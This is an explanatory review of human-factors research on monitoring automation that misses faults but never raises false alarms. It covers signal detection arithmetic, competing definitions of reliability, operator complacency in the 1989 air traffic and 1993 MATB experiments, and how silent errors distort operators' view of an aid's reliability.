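# Automation that misses faults but never gives false alarms: how operators respond to the faults it misses

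## What does it mean for automation to miss faults but never give a false alarm?

Miss-only automation is a monitoring system that sometimes fails to report a fault but never reports one that isn't there. When it is silent, usually nothing is wrong. A person normally supervises the system and has to catch the faults it misses, often while doing another job such as flying an aircraft or steering a vehicle.

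Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have worried about this arrangement since at least the early 1980s, when they began writing about "complacent" pilots in automated cockpits. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024), a doctoral dissertation on how operators respond to fallible aids, links inappropriate use of automation to the grounding of the cruise ship Royal Majesty and to a fatal Tesla crash in Mountain View, California. The systems discussed here mostly do what Schuler calls diagnosis, which means they take in raw information, infer whether there is a problem, and leave the outcome to the operator.

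### Four outcomes and a threshold

At any moment, a fault is either present or absent, and the automation either reports one or does not. These possibilities make up the four outcomes of signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of decisions under noisy evidence.

| | Fault | No fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Silence** | Miss | Correct silence |

(The technical literature has "correct rejection" for correct silence.) In miss-only automation the false-alarm cell is empty.

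A detector makes errors because healthy and faulty machinery can produce the same readings. The temperature of a sound engine varies, and the temperature of a failing one may return to the normal range. A simple detector reduces its evidence to a single number and sounds the alarm when that number passes a threshold. Its performance depends on its sensitivity and on the threshold, which the designer chooses. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the evidence separates faults from ordinary noise, and it depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms.

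Suppose that readings from healthy and faulty machinery follow bell curves of equal width, with averages two standard deviations apart, so that d′ is 2. With the threshold halfway between the averages, the detector catches 84% of faults and gives a false alarm in 16% of healthy cases. Raise the threshold by two standard deviations and false alarms almost vanish, to about one healthy case in 740. The hit rate, which is the share of real faults that the automation reports, drops to 16%. The detector is exactly as good as before at telling faults from noise, only much harder to set off. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, give the usual measure of where a threshold lies:

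c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into standard deviations on the bell curve. The halfway setting has a c of 0 and the strict setting a c of 2. A detector with a positive c is called "conservative" because it is biased against giving alarms, and one with a negative c is called "liberal".

Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* shows the same trade-off in an experiment on cockpit traffic displays. Student pilots watched for aircraft on a conflicting course with the help of an imperfect alert. Of 80 aircraft, 46 were real conflicts. At a neutral threshold, the alert missed 10 conflicts and gave 10 false alarms. At a lower threshold, it missed 4 and gave 16 false alarms, for the same total of 20 errors. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect, and miss-only automation has a threshold so high that every remaining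 error is a miss.

Most designers of safety alarms prefer false alarms to missed faults. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* finds that alarm practice across domains still tends towards excess false positives, because a missed emergency may be so much worse than a needless alert. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, describe the same policy in systems that search sonar images for underwater mines. With so many false alarms, people stop believing them. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the resulting "cry wolf" phenomenon, in which operators respond late to alarms or ignore them.

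Much of the evidence on miss-only automation comes from laboratories, where experimenters can script the errors. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, gave one group of students an aid that reported 8 of 40 faults and never gave a false alarm. In the first experiment of *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver*, the warning sometimes failed to sound for a road hazard but never sounded without one. Scripting lets researchers study misses separately from the annoyance that false alarms cause.

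### What an alarm or a silence is worth

The hit rate is the proportion of faults that trigger an alarm. But an operator knows whether the alarm has sounded and wants to know whether there is a fault. Two other quantities give the probability of a fault when there is an alarm and when there is silence.

Positive predictive value = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)

Negative predictive value = correct silences ÷ (correct silences + misses)

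Positive predictive value is the probability that there is a fault when the automation gives an alarm, and false alarms lower it. Negative predictive value is the probability that there is no fault when the automation gives no alarm, and misses lower it.

An invented example shows how differently the two can behave. A working session of a little under three hours is divided into 1,000 ten-second windows, 16 of which contain a fault. A miss-only monitor reports 14 of the 16. The table compares it with a monitor that catches the same 14 faults but adds 14 false alarms, and with a dead monitor that reports nothing.

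| | Miss-only monitor | With 14 false alarms | Dead monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Misses | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| False alarms | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Correct silences | 984 | 970 | 984 |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 50% | no alarms |
| Negative predictive value | 99.80% | 99.79% | 98.40% |
| Hit rate | 87.5% | 87.5% | 0% |
| Share of all judgements correct | 99.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

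Every alarm from the miss-only monitor is right, and its silence is right in 984 of 986 windows, yet it still misses one fault in eight. With fourteen false alarms, an error in only 1.4% of the fault-free windows, an alarm is right only half the time, while silence is still right in 970 of 972 windows. The dead monitor is useless, yet its silence is right 98.4% of the time because faults are rare and nearly every ten-second window is free of them.

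For miss-only automation the arithmetic reduces to one line. If p is the share of windows with a fault and H is the hit rate, then

Negative predictive value = (1 − p) ÷ (1 − pH)

When p is 0.016, raising H from 0 to 1 raises the chance that silence is correct only from 98.4% to 100%. Silence is less reliable when faults are common. Half the trials that Dixon and colleagues ran contained a fault, so for the miss-only group, silence was correct in only 40 of the 72 trials in which the automation gave no alarm, or 56%. Operators can therefore learn little from a miss rate about how far to trust silence unless they also know how common faults are.

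Rarity has an equally large effect on alarms. Wickens and Colcombe note that when dangerous events are rare, a designer who insists on a low miss rate must accept many false alarms, and that in some air traffic control systems well over half of conflict alerts may be false. A monitor as good as the miss-only one in the table is hard to build. To catch 87.5% of faults with fewer than one false alarm in 984 healthy windows, a detector that follows the bell-curve model needs a sensitivity (d′) above roughly 4.2. Schuler considers a d′ of about 5 near-perfect discrimination.

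The ten-second window is also arbitrary. If the same session is divided into five-second windows, and each fault still falls inside one of them, silence is correct in 1,984 of 1,986 silent windows, or 99.9%, though the monitor has not improved. The hit rate stays at 87.5% whatever the window length.

### Two meanings of "reliability"

Studies of imperfect automation nearly always state reliability as a percentage, but they do not all define it the same way. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, an experiment on which much of the later work on complacency builds, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) defined reliability as the percentage of malfunctions that the automation detected, which is its hit rate. In an earlier report on the research, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), automation with "high" reliability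 (87.5%) detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block, and automation with "low" reliability (56.25%) detected 9 of the 16.

Dixon and colleagues counted every correct judgement, including correct silences. Their miss-only aid was "60% reliable" because it was right on 48 of 80 trials, with 8 hits and 40 correct silences, although its hit rate was only 20%. Another group in the same experiment had an aid that reported all 40 faults but also raised false alarms on 32 of the 40 fault-free trials. That aid was also "60% reliable", but its hit rate was 100%, so it would have been perfectly reliable by the 1993 definition.

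The choice probably has to do with the task. Dixon and colleagues divided their experiment into separate 30-second trials, so they could count the times the aid was correctly silent. The gauges in the complacency experiments moved continuously, so there was no natural way to count correct silences.

The hit rate does not count false alarms, and the share of correct judgements can make a monitor look better than it is when faults are rare. In the 1,000-window example, the dead monitor scores 98.4% on this second measure, the same as the monitor that catches 14 faults but gives 14 false alarms.

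This matters when comparing figures from different studies. Schuler cites a synthesis of 20 studies by Wickens and Dixon, which found that a diagnostic aid with a reliability below about 0.7 left people worse off than no aid at all. Wickens and Colcombe, citing the same synthesis, put the cutoff at around 0.75 and pair it with a d′ of 1.35. A detector with that sensitivity and a neutral threshold gets 75% of its judgements right, so the cutoff appears to refer to the share of correct judgements. The 56.25% in the complacency experiments is a hit rate and should not be compared with it.

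### Reliance, compliance and complacency

Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguished between compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting as if there is a fault when the automation reports one, and reliance is acting as if all is well while the automation is silent. Both terms describe observable behaviour, as *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses, and neither implies a particular state of mind. For example, a pilot may leave the gauges unchecked out of trust in the monitor, or because a difficult approach leaves no time to look at them.

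According to Meyer's analysis, which Wiczorek and colleagues summarise, a rational operator would base compliance only on the positive predictive value and reliance only on the negative predictive value. Later experiments tested whether people keep the two separate. When automation misses faults but never gives a false alarm, every alarm is right, so a rational operator should always comply. In the early complacency experiment, operators did not even have to respond to alarms, because the computer itself corrected each fault it detected. Their response keys did not work while it did so, and they had to act only when the automation missed a fault.

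The operator's only remaining choice is how much to rely on the automation. In most of these settings, the operator can check the raw data, meaning the gauges, images or displays that show the state of the system without the automation's help. Checking takes time and attention away from other work, so in practice the operator has to decide how often to do it.

Complacency is checking automation less than one should, so that its failures go unnoticed. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* finds three elements on which most definitions agree: a person monitors an automated system, the person checks it less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result. An older definition, from the coding manual of NASA's aviation incident database, refers to "an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". Both definitions depend on a standard that someone has to set.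 In the 1,000-window example, an operator would watch the gauges for nearly three hours to catch two faults. Whether skipping most of that watching is complacent depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and what else the operator has to do, and researchers disagree about how to decide.

An omission error is an operator's failure to act on a problem because the automation did not report it. This is narrower than complacency and easier to observe. (*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* uses "errors of omission" differently, for a failure to act on an accurate signal.) Complacency makes omission errors more likely, but either can occur without the other. An operator who checks the gauges at sensible intervals will still miss a fault that comes and goes between checks, and one who never checks will make no omission errors as long as the automation reports every fault.

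Automation that misses faults but never gives a false alarm could plausibly make operators check the gauges either less or more. When it misses a fault, nothing changes to alert the operator. In the simulation that Parasuraman and colleagues used, a green "OK" light stayed on above the gauges while the fault went unreported. Every alarm is right, and so is nearly every silence, which might make operators complacent. But operators who know that the system misses faults also know that its silence doesn't guarantee that all is well, so they have a standing reason to look at the gauges. Dixon and colleagues expected more misses to reduce reliance and draw attention from the operator's other task back to the raw data. Two decades later, researchers are still testing how an aid's bias towards one kind of error affects operators. Most recently, *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors*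 (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a simulated drone that has to avoid collisions.

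## How many of the missed faults do people catch?

Researchers cannot easily see how closely a person is checking a monitor, so they program the automation to give no alarm for certain faults and count how many of those the person reports. They also need a comparison group without automation, because people watching gauges on their own overlook some faults too. Early experiments gave conflicting results. In one from 1989, people with an automated aid caught almost as many of the faults it missed as people without an aid did. In the best-known experiment, from 1993, one group overlooked two-thirds of the faults the automation missed.

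### An air traffic alert that missed two conflicts

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration was planning computer aids that would warn air traffic controllers about aircraft that might collide. Its planners accepted that the aids would miss some problems and that controllers would have to stay alert for those. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, tested whether people could do this. They expected people with an aid to rely on it more and search less as a long session went on, so that the harm would be greatest towards the end.

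Forty university students with no training in air traffic control watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each with a small block of text showing its altitude and speed. The students looked for two kinds of event. In one, three Xs replaced an aircraft's altitude, which meant that its transponder had failed. In the other, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude. The Xs were easy to see, but students had to keep comparing numbers across the screen to find a matching pair of altitudes. An event lasted 90 seconds unless the student dealt with it sooner.

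Half the students had an aid that displayed a message whenever it detected two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path. The experimenters told them that the aid would probably miss a few such pairs, and that an important part of their job was to back it up. It missed two, one about 15 minutes into the session and one in the last 10 to 15 minutes. The other half saw the same traffic with no aid.

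| | Early missed conflict | Late missed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Students with the aid who caught it | 20 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Students without the aid who caught it | 20 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average time to notice, with the aid | 28.2 seconds | 26.0 seconds |
| Average time to notice, without the aid | 14.1 seconds | 23.9 seconds |

Students with the aid caught 35 of the 40 conflicts it missed, and students without it caught 36 of the same 40. The aided students were clearly slower only in noticing the first one, and even then some were quick while others took very long. By the end of the session the gap had almost closed. The aided students had hardly become any faster, but the students without the aid had slowed down, as people usually do after two hours of comparing numbers.

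The result went against the prediction, perhaps because of how the task was designed. The aid didn't report the Xs, so students who had it still needed to scan all sixteen blocks of text for them. The Xs appeared exactly where the altitudes did, which gave these students a good reason to keep looking at the raw data, however the aid affected their search for matching altitudes. The two groups found the Xs equally quickly, and neither slowed down over the two hours.

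Students also had to check each alert, using the aircraft's directions to work out whether a conflict was likely, because two aircraft at the same altitude may be flying apart. A two-hour session contained 24 same-altitude pairs, of which 12 were in conflict. The aid missed two pairs, both in conflict, so 10 of its 22 alerts marked a conflict and the other 12 marked pairs that needed no change of altitude. As a detector of matching altitudes, the aid was miss-only, with a hit rate of 92% and a positive predictive value of 100%. If only real conflicts count as faults, its hit rate was 83% and its positive predictive value was 45%.

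Thackray and Touchstone attributed the result to motivation. In their experience, students took these simulations seriously and often behaved as if they were controlling real aircraft. They suggested that students who saw themselves mainly as the computer's backup had made the effort to stay attentive. Afterwards, both groups gave similar ratings of their effort and attentiveness.

Each student had only two missed conflicts, so the experiment could easily have overlooked a moderate effect. If the 40 observations in each group are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 16 percentage points worse with the aid to about 11 points better. Thackray and Touchstone also doubted that a two-hour study could establish what would happen with future systems that almost never failed. They thought the answer might require long field studies in which researchers introduced occasional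 errors into real or very realistic work.

### The 1993 experiments

The study that shaped later research gave participants much less reason to check the automation. Parasuraman and colleagues ran two experiments on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery (MATB), a computer flight simulation that combines tracking, fuel management and gauge monitoring. Their 1992 technical report describes the first experiment in detail. In it, 24 adults, none of them pilots, did the tracking and fuel tasks by hand throughout. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and switched pumps on and off to move fuel from supply tanks and hold the two main tanks at a set level.

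Automation handled the third task, monitoring four gauges that showed temperature and pressure. The pointers always moved slightly around the middle of their scales. When a fault occurred, one pointer began to move around a different point. If the computer detected the fault, it corrected it and a red light came on. If the computer missed the fault, the light stayed off, and the operator had to notice that the pointer was moving in the wrong place and press the key for that gauge. The pointer then jumped back to the centre and stood still for 1.5 seconds. A fault that nobody caught disappeared ten seconds after it began, without any message.

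The red light never gave a false alarm. Unlike Thackray and Touchstone's students, the operators never had to judge an alert, and they had nothing else to look for on the gauges.

The automation's hit rate stayed at either 87.5% or 56.25% for half the participants, leaving them two or seven of the sixteen faults in each ten-minute block to catch. For the other half, it alternated between the two values every ten minutes. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on complacency gives the lower figure as 52%, which appears to be a mistake. The technical report gives 56.25%, as does *Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems*, a review by Singh, Singh and colleagues whose first author also worked on the original study.

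Before the automated blocks, the experimenters told participants to concentrate on tracking and fuel because the computer would monitor the gauges. They also said that the automation was not completely reliable, and that participants had to supervise it and handle any fault it missed. Each participant then completed four half-hour sessions. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a complete failure.

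Participants caught 33% of the faults the automation missed when its hit rate was constant and 82% when it alternated. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that. The alternating group soon passed 80%, while detection in the constant group stayed low. When the automation stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the alternating group.

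Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this difference because they thought that people make up their minds too early about automation that always behaves the same way. The participants who caught more missed faults did no worse at tracking and fuel management, and they reacted to the faults they caught about as quickly as the other group did.

The participants also had experience of monitoring the gauges by hand, and in that condition they caught more than 70% of faults. A constant hit rate therefore seems to have cut detection by more than half. The effect on the whole system, computer and operator together, is a matter of simple arithmetic. With H as the hit rate and D as the share of missed faults that the operator catches,

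Share of all faults caught = H + (1 − H) × D

When H is 56.25% and D is 33%, the total is about 71%. The computer and the operator together did roughly as well as an operator working alone in practice. With a constant hit rate of 87.5% the total is about 92%, a large improvement on working alone even though the operator still overlooked two-thirds of what the computer missed. (This uses the same D for both hit rates because the two constant subgroups did not differ significantly.)

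The comparison with manual monitoring is weaker than it looks, because the manual figure comes from a practice period of only ten minutes and much else changed when the automation took over. The experimenters asked participants to give equal attention to all three tasks during practice, but later told them to concentrate on the two tasks other than monitoring. Participants were also fresh during practice, and they had to catch all sixteen faults themselves, compared with two or seven later. No group monitored the gauges by hand for the full two hours, whereas Thackray and Touchstone's unaided students watched the radar screen for that long. The fall from more than 70% to 33% therefore combines the effects of automation, instructions, tiredness and the rarity of faults.

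Another experiment in the same technical report gives some reason to think that tiredness alone did not cause the fall. Participants did the three tasks in ten-minute blocks, with one task automated in every third block. They went through this cycle four times, with rests in between. Those who monitored the gauges by hand improved with practice, and Parasuraman and colleagues thought their accuracy might have been close to its ceiling. But the rests and frequent changes of task made that experiment less monotonous than two hours of steady automation.

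Comparing constant with alternating hit rates avoids most of these problems. Both groups had the same instructions and worked for the same length of time. Over a pair of blocks, the alternating automation detected 23 of 32 faults (72%), the same as the average rate for the two constant subgroups. Tiredness, instructions and the overall number of missed faults therefore cannot explain the gap between 33% and 82%.

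This comparison also shows that people can monitor miss-only automation well, which limits the experiment's evidence against it. The alternating automation was miss-only too, yet its operators caught 82% of the missed faults, at least as high a share as people caught in manual practice. The low figure came from misses combined with a constant hit rate and two other tasks that needed continuous attention.

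In the second experiment, sixteen people monitored the automated gauges with no tracking or fuel management to do. They caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whether its hit rate was constant or alternating. The displaced pointers were thus easy enough to see for anyone looking at them. The participants in the first experiment, who also had the other tasks to do, either had no attention to spare or were not inclined to give it to the gauges. Detection rates alone don't show whether they were wrong to attend to the other tasks instead.

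The time limit also helps to explain why the result differs so much from the 1989 result. A fault that the automation missed on the MATB gauges disappeared after ten seconds, whereas a missed conflict on the radar screen lasted for 90. Thackray and Touchstone's aided students took 28 seconds on average to notice the first missed conflict, and this still counted as a detection. With a ten-second limit, most delays of that kind would have counted as failures. The tasks are too different for a direct conversion, but a person who looks at the raw data every half-minute will do very well on the radar task and badly on the gauges.

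Outside the laboratory, too, the harm from infrequent checking depends on how long a fault stays visible and how soon it becomes dangerous. Finding a slow leak two minutes late may do no harm, but a driver who notices a stationary car two seconds late may crash.

### When the automation fails only once

Even the better automation in the 1993 study missed two faults every ten minutes, far more than anyone would accept in a cockpit. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that operators would also overlook failures of automation that was 99% to 100% reliable. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to that level of reliability in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* by having the automation fail only once in a session. Participants who did all three tasks caught the failure 58% of the time, while those who only monitored the gauges caught it 88% of the time.

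This confirmed that the other tasks draw attention away from the gauges. It also showed that people overlook some failures even when monitoring is their only job. They overlooked roughly one in eight here, compared with almost none in the 1993 study, where the automation missed faults repeatedly.

The 58% is higher than the 33% from 1993, although failures were much rarer. This doesn't show that people watch more closely when automation seldom fails, because the 33% is an average over many missed faults spread across nearly two hours, while the 58% comes from single events, each either noticed or not. In both studies, people with three tasks overlooked far more failures than people with one.

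Researchers still use the single-failure method because it resembles real work with reliable systems, where an operator may go months without meeting an error. An operator who has never seen the automation fail must rely on what other people have said about its reliability. In *Detecting a Single Automation Failure*, Bowden, Griffiths and colleagues (2023) therefore examined the effect of the reliability participants expected, rather than what they had experienced, using the single-failure method in simulated air traffic control.

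### Does a higher hit rate make people less watchful?

In the first of the 1993 experiments, people whose automation had a constant hit rate of 87.5% caught about the same share of missed faults as people whose automation had a constant hit rate of 56.25%. Parasuraman and colleagues called this somewhat surprising. One would expect people to check automation less when it misses fewer faults. But the experiment could have detected only a very large difference. Its 24 participants were divided among four schedules, which left only about six for each. At the higher hit rate, each person had just two missed faults to catch in a block, so each fault counted for half of that person's score for the block.

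Later studies mostly found the expected effect. May, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) compared a wider range of hit rates and found that operators caught a smaller share of the missed faults as the hit rate rose. Singh, Tiwari and Singh (2009), in *Effects of Automation Reliability and Training on Automation-Induced Complacency*, tested 120 people, five times as many as the first 1993 experiment, on a similar flight simulation with low, moderate and high reliability. Consistently high reliability made participants worse at detecting the automation's failures. Participants also reported a lower mental workload after the test than before it. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied automation that hardly ever failed and found that people monitored it less well as its reliability increased.

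People may have trusted the better automation too much, but these results could also have occurred because it left them fewer faults to find. If sixteen faults occur in every block, raising the hit rate from 56.25% to 87.5% cuts the number left for the operator from seven to two. People are generally worse at finding things that seldom appear, whether or not a machine is helping them. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to raise the number of faults along with the hit rate, so that operators with good and poor automation had the same number of missed faults to find.

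By contrast, *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019) found that people detected failures about equally well on automated displays with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. The 96 participants supervised all three displays at once. They did worse when the workload was high, which fits the earlier findings about competing tasks.

The difference in method probably matters. In the earlier studies each person used one automated system, and the experimenters compared people whose systems differed in quality. In the 2019 experiment each person had a good, a middling and a poor display side by side. Participants seem to have formed one opinion of the whole set and divided their attention fairly evenly. So people may relax with a reliable system when it is the only one they have, yet fail to check the least reliable of several more closely. The displays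 in the 2019 experiment also gave false alarms, so the percentages are not hit rates.

Even if a higher hit rate does make people less watchful, the operator and the automation together can still catch more faults, unless the loss of watchfulness is very large. With a hit rate of 56.25%, the automation misses seven faults out of sixteen. If the operator catches a third of those, between four and five go uncaught. With a hit rate of 87.5%, the automation misses two, so at most two go uncaught, even if the operator never looks at the gauges. To match that, an operator with the poorer automation would have to catch five of the seven missed faults, or 71%, about the rate people achieved in manual practice.

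That calculation counts every fault equally. The result would be different if the faults that the better automation still missed were the most dangerous ones, or the hardest for a person to recognise without warning. The MATB experiments could not test this, because the faults that the automation missed looked just like those it caught.

### Display position, training and practice

In the early experiments, the gauges were at the edge of the screen and the manual tasks were in the middle, so participants might have missed faults because they did not look far enough to the side. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* by moving the automated gauges to the centre. According to the 2008 review by Singh and colleagues, the position of the display made no difference to complacency. They conclude that the problem is one of attention, not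 just of where people look. Designers therefore cannot expect to solve it by moving the display.

More training did not help much either. The same review describes a study in which participants did all three tasks by hand for 30 or 60 minutes before the automation took over. The extra half-hour did not reduce complacency, and both groups still caught fewer missed faults when the hit rate was constant than when it varied. In a later study from the same research group, people with longer training caught slightly more missed faults, but the difference was not statistically significant. Detection got worse within sessions and from one session to the next, however long the training was.

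These results make sense if the participants already knew how to do the job. In 1993, people with only ten minutes of practice could catch most faults by hand, and people with nothing else to do caught nearly all of them. Lack of skill was not the main difficulty, and an hour of practice doesn't give people more time to look at the gauges while they are tracking a target, or a stronger reason to look.

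In another experiment that Singh and colleagues describe, telling participants how well they were performing also did not help them detect more of the automation's failures, whether the feedback was about success or failure. Feedback about success did make the work seem less effortful.

Giving the monitoring task back to the operator for a short time did help. The review reports an experiment by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy in which the automation had a constant hit rate of 87.5%. In one group, every participant monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, participants did this only if they had caught fewer than 55% of the missed faults up to that point. A tone and a message on the screen announced the change 30 seconds in advance. The automation then took over again, with another warning.

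During the first 40 minutes, the groups had been equally good at catching faults the automation missed. Detection improved after the manual block. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, likewise found that a temporary return to manual work improved later monitoring of the automation, whether the return followed a fixed schedule or depended on the operator's performance.

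Ten minutes of manual monitoring in the middle of the work helped, but an extra 30 minutes beforehand did not, and timing may explain the difference. Manual work before the automation starts cannot interrupt a habit of ignoring the gauges, because the habit has not yet formed. A manual block in the middle forces people to look at the gauges again and gives them sixteen faults to deal with in ten minutes, instead of the previous two. The experiment cannot separate the effect of looking at the gauges from that of seeing more faults. It also does not show how long the benefit would last in a working day, since the automated period after the manual block lasted only 40 minutes.

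Most participants in this research were students or other people without flying experience. But in one follow-up, Singh and colleagues report that pilots were similarly poor at monitoring the automation in the MATB simulation, so inexperience alone is unlikely to explain the effect.

### Without false alarms there is no comparison

Neither Thackray and Touchstone's experiment nor the MATB studies included a condition in which the automation gave false alarms. The researchers varied the hit rate, its constancy, the number of other tasks, the position of the gauges and the amount of training. Their results show that people with competing work overlook many silent failures, and overlook more when the automation's performance is constant, but they cannot show whether operators would have been more watchful if some of the alarms had been false.

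The 2019 experiment with three displays included both kinds of error, and its participants failed to detect misses about two and a half times as often as false alarms. An operator who gets a false alarm at least knows where to look, but a miss gives no such cue. Because every participant encountered both kinds, the experiment compares how easily people notice each kind of error from the same system. It doesn't show whether people who encountered only misses would have checked that system less.

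## What can an operator learn about reliability when the errors are silent?

Operators get an alarm when miss-only automation detects a fault, but they discover a miss only if they check the raw data while the fault is still present. Operators who judge the automation by what they have seen should therefore overestimate its reliability, and the less they check, the more they should overestimate it. Yet when researchers ask people to estimate the reliability of an imperfect aid, the estimates are often too low.

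### Which errors an operator can see

An operator notices a false alarm and can find out that it is false by checking the gauges. If the operator checks only one alarm in five, picked at random, the share of false alarms among those checked will on average match the share among all alarms. Checking fewer alarms makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The operator also knows which alarms went unchecked.

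Operators can't keep a similar tally of misses. Missed faults on the MATB gauges lasted only ten seconds, so a participant who looked up from the tracking task two seconds after one ended saw normal gauges and a green light, just as if there had been no fault.

The size of the resulting error follows from two quantities in the previous section: the hit rate, H, and the share of missed faults that the operator catches, D. The operator learns of every fault the automation reports (H) and of the missed faults that he or she catches, which make up (1 − H) × D of the total. Judged by the faults the operator knows about,

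Apparent hit rate = H ÷ (H + (1 − H) × D)

| Share of missed faults the operator catches | Apparent hit rate when the true rate is 87.5% | Apparent hit rate when the true rate is 56.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.5% | 56.25% |
| 82% | 89.5% | 61% |
| 33% | 95.5% | 80% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

The two middle rows use the detection rates that Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 for alternating and constant automation. At the lower rate, a monitor that misses nearly half of all faults appears to miss only a fifth. Any monitor that gives alarms at all appears perfect to an operator who never checks for missed faults.

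These are long-run averages, and a short experience can be more misleading. With a hit rate of 87.5%, the automation missed two faults in each ten-minute block. An operator with a 33% chance of catching each fault the automation misses has a 45% chance of catching neither, and so of finishing the first block without having seen a failure. For an operator with an 82% chance of catching each one, the figure is 3%.

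### How less checking could lead to still less

Suppose an operator glances at the gauges at regular intervals and recognises any fault at once. If faults last ten seconds, an operator who looks every 12 seconds sees 83% of them, and one who looks every 30 seconds sees a third. An operator who goes from looking every 12 seconds to every 30 therefore sees fewer failures. To that operator the automation seems to have improved, which may seem a good reason to look even less often.

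In an invented example, the automation's true hit rate stays at 87.5%, and it misses 12 faults an hour. After each one-hour session, the operator calculates what percentage of the faults they know about were missed by the automation. In the next session, they check just often enough to catch four times that percentage of the automation's misses.

| Session | Missed faults the operator catches | Apparent hit rate | Misses noticed in the hour | Share of all faults caught by automation and operator |
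|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 89.5% | 9.8 | 98% |
| 2 | 42% | 94.3% | 5.0 | 93% |
| 3 | 23% | 96.9% | 2.7 | 90% |
| 4 | 13% | 98.2% | 1.5 | 89% |

By the fourth session the operator has almost stopped contributing, even though the automation appears better than ever. But the outcome depends on how strongly people react to the misses they notice. If the multiplier for that reaction were eight instead of four, checking would slowly increase until the operator caught everything. Checking would fall towards zero with any multiplier of seven or less.

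This is an illustration, not a finding. It assumes the operator remembers every event perfectly and has no other source of information. Real operators read incident reports, talk to colleagues and sometimes learn of a fault that nobody caught from its consequences, such as an engine stopping.

The illusion that the automation has improved also depends on what operators count. It arises only when they compare the number of misses they notice with the number of alarms, because only the number of misses depends on how often they look. Operators who also counted their glances could work out what proportion of them found a missed fault, and would see that the automation had not improved. In the example, missed faults are present for 120 seconds of every hour, so one glance in 30 will find one. As long as glances are at least ten seconds apart, that proportion stays the same however often the operator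 looks.

An operator who knew how many faults to expect could work out the hit rate by counting alarms. With sixteen faults in ten minutes, the better automation in the 1993 study gave 14 alarms and the poorer gave 9. In most real work nobody knows the number of faults, so an hour without alarms could mean either that the machinery is sound or that the monitor has stopped working.

### Making up one's mind too early

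Parasuraman and colleagues based their prediction about constant automation on a different idea, which the psychologist Ellen Langer called "premature cognitive commitment". This is an opinion that a person forms on first meeting something and does not reconsider when it turns up again in the same form. Automation with a constant hit rate gives operators no occasion to reconsider their first opinion of it. Operators do get that occasion when the automation alternates between ten good minutes and ten poor ones, and they did catch far more of the missed faults under those conditions.

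In the invented example, operators keep learning but from one-sided evidence, whereas Langer's idea is that they stop learning. These explanations lead to different predictions for the participants whose automation had a constant hit rate. If participants detected 33% of the faults the automation missed, those with the poorer automation would have found that it missed a fifth of the faults they knew about, compared with less than a twentieth for those with the better automation. Only about 6% of the group with the poorer automation would have gone through the first ten minutes without noticing a miss. If people adjusted their checking to the failures they saw, that group should have watched more closely. But both groups caught about the same share of the faults the automation missed.

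That result fits Langer's idea of premature commitment better, because the idea links operators' watchfulness to how much the automation's behaviour varies, not to how well it performs. But the experiment was too small to rule out the expected difference, and most later studies found that difference.

One-sided evidence alone does not explain why people watched alternating automation so much more closely, since the overall share of missed faults was the same. A change in the number of alarms may have contributed. Under the alternating schedule, the red light came on more often in one block than in the next, so an attentive participant could have noticed a change without catching any misses. The experiment cannot show whether participants responded to the change in alarms, the change in misses, or both.

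### Learned carelessness

In their 2010 review of complacency research, Parasuraman and Manzey describe two feedback loops that could change an operator's behaviour over time. In the self-reinforcing loop, the operator relies on the automation, nothing bad happens, and the operator becomes more inclined to rely on it. They compare this to "learned carelessness", in which people who take a shortcut without coming to harm gradually come to treat it as safe. In the other loop, operators who notice a failure trust the automation less and check it more.

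Learned carelessness can develop even when operators judge the hit rate correctly. An operator may know that the automation misses one fault in eight and still stop looking for faults, because the missed ones never seem to do any damage. The MATB gauges were well suited to producing this carelessness, because overlooking a fault had no visible consequences.

There is some direct evidence that experience both raises and lowers trust. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an experiment in which Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch followed people's trust in an automated aid through 20 successes and one or two failures. Participants rated their trust five times, and their ratings fell sharply after the failures. The researchers concluded that positive and negative feedback loops both shape trust.

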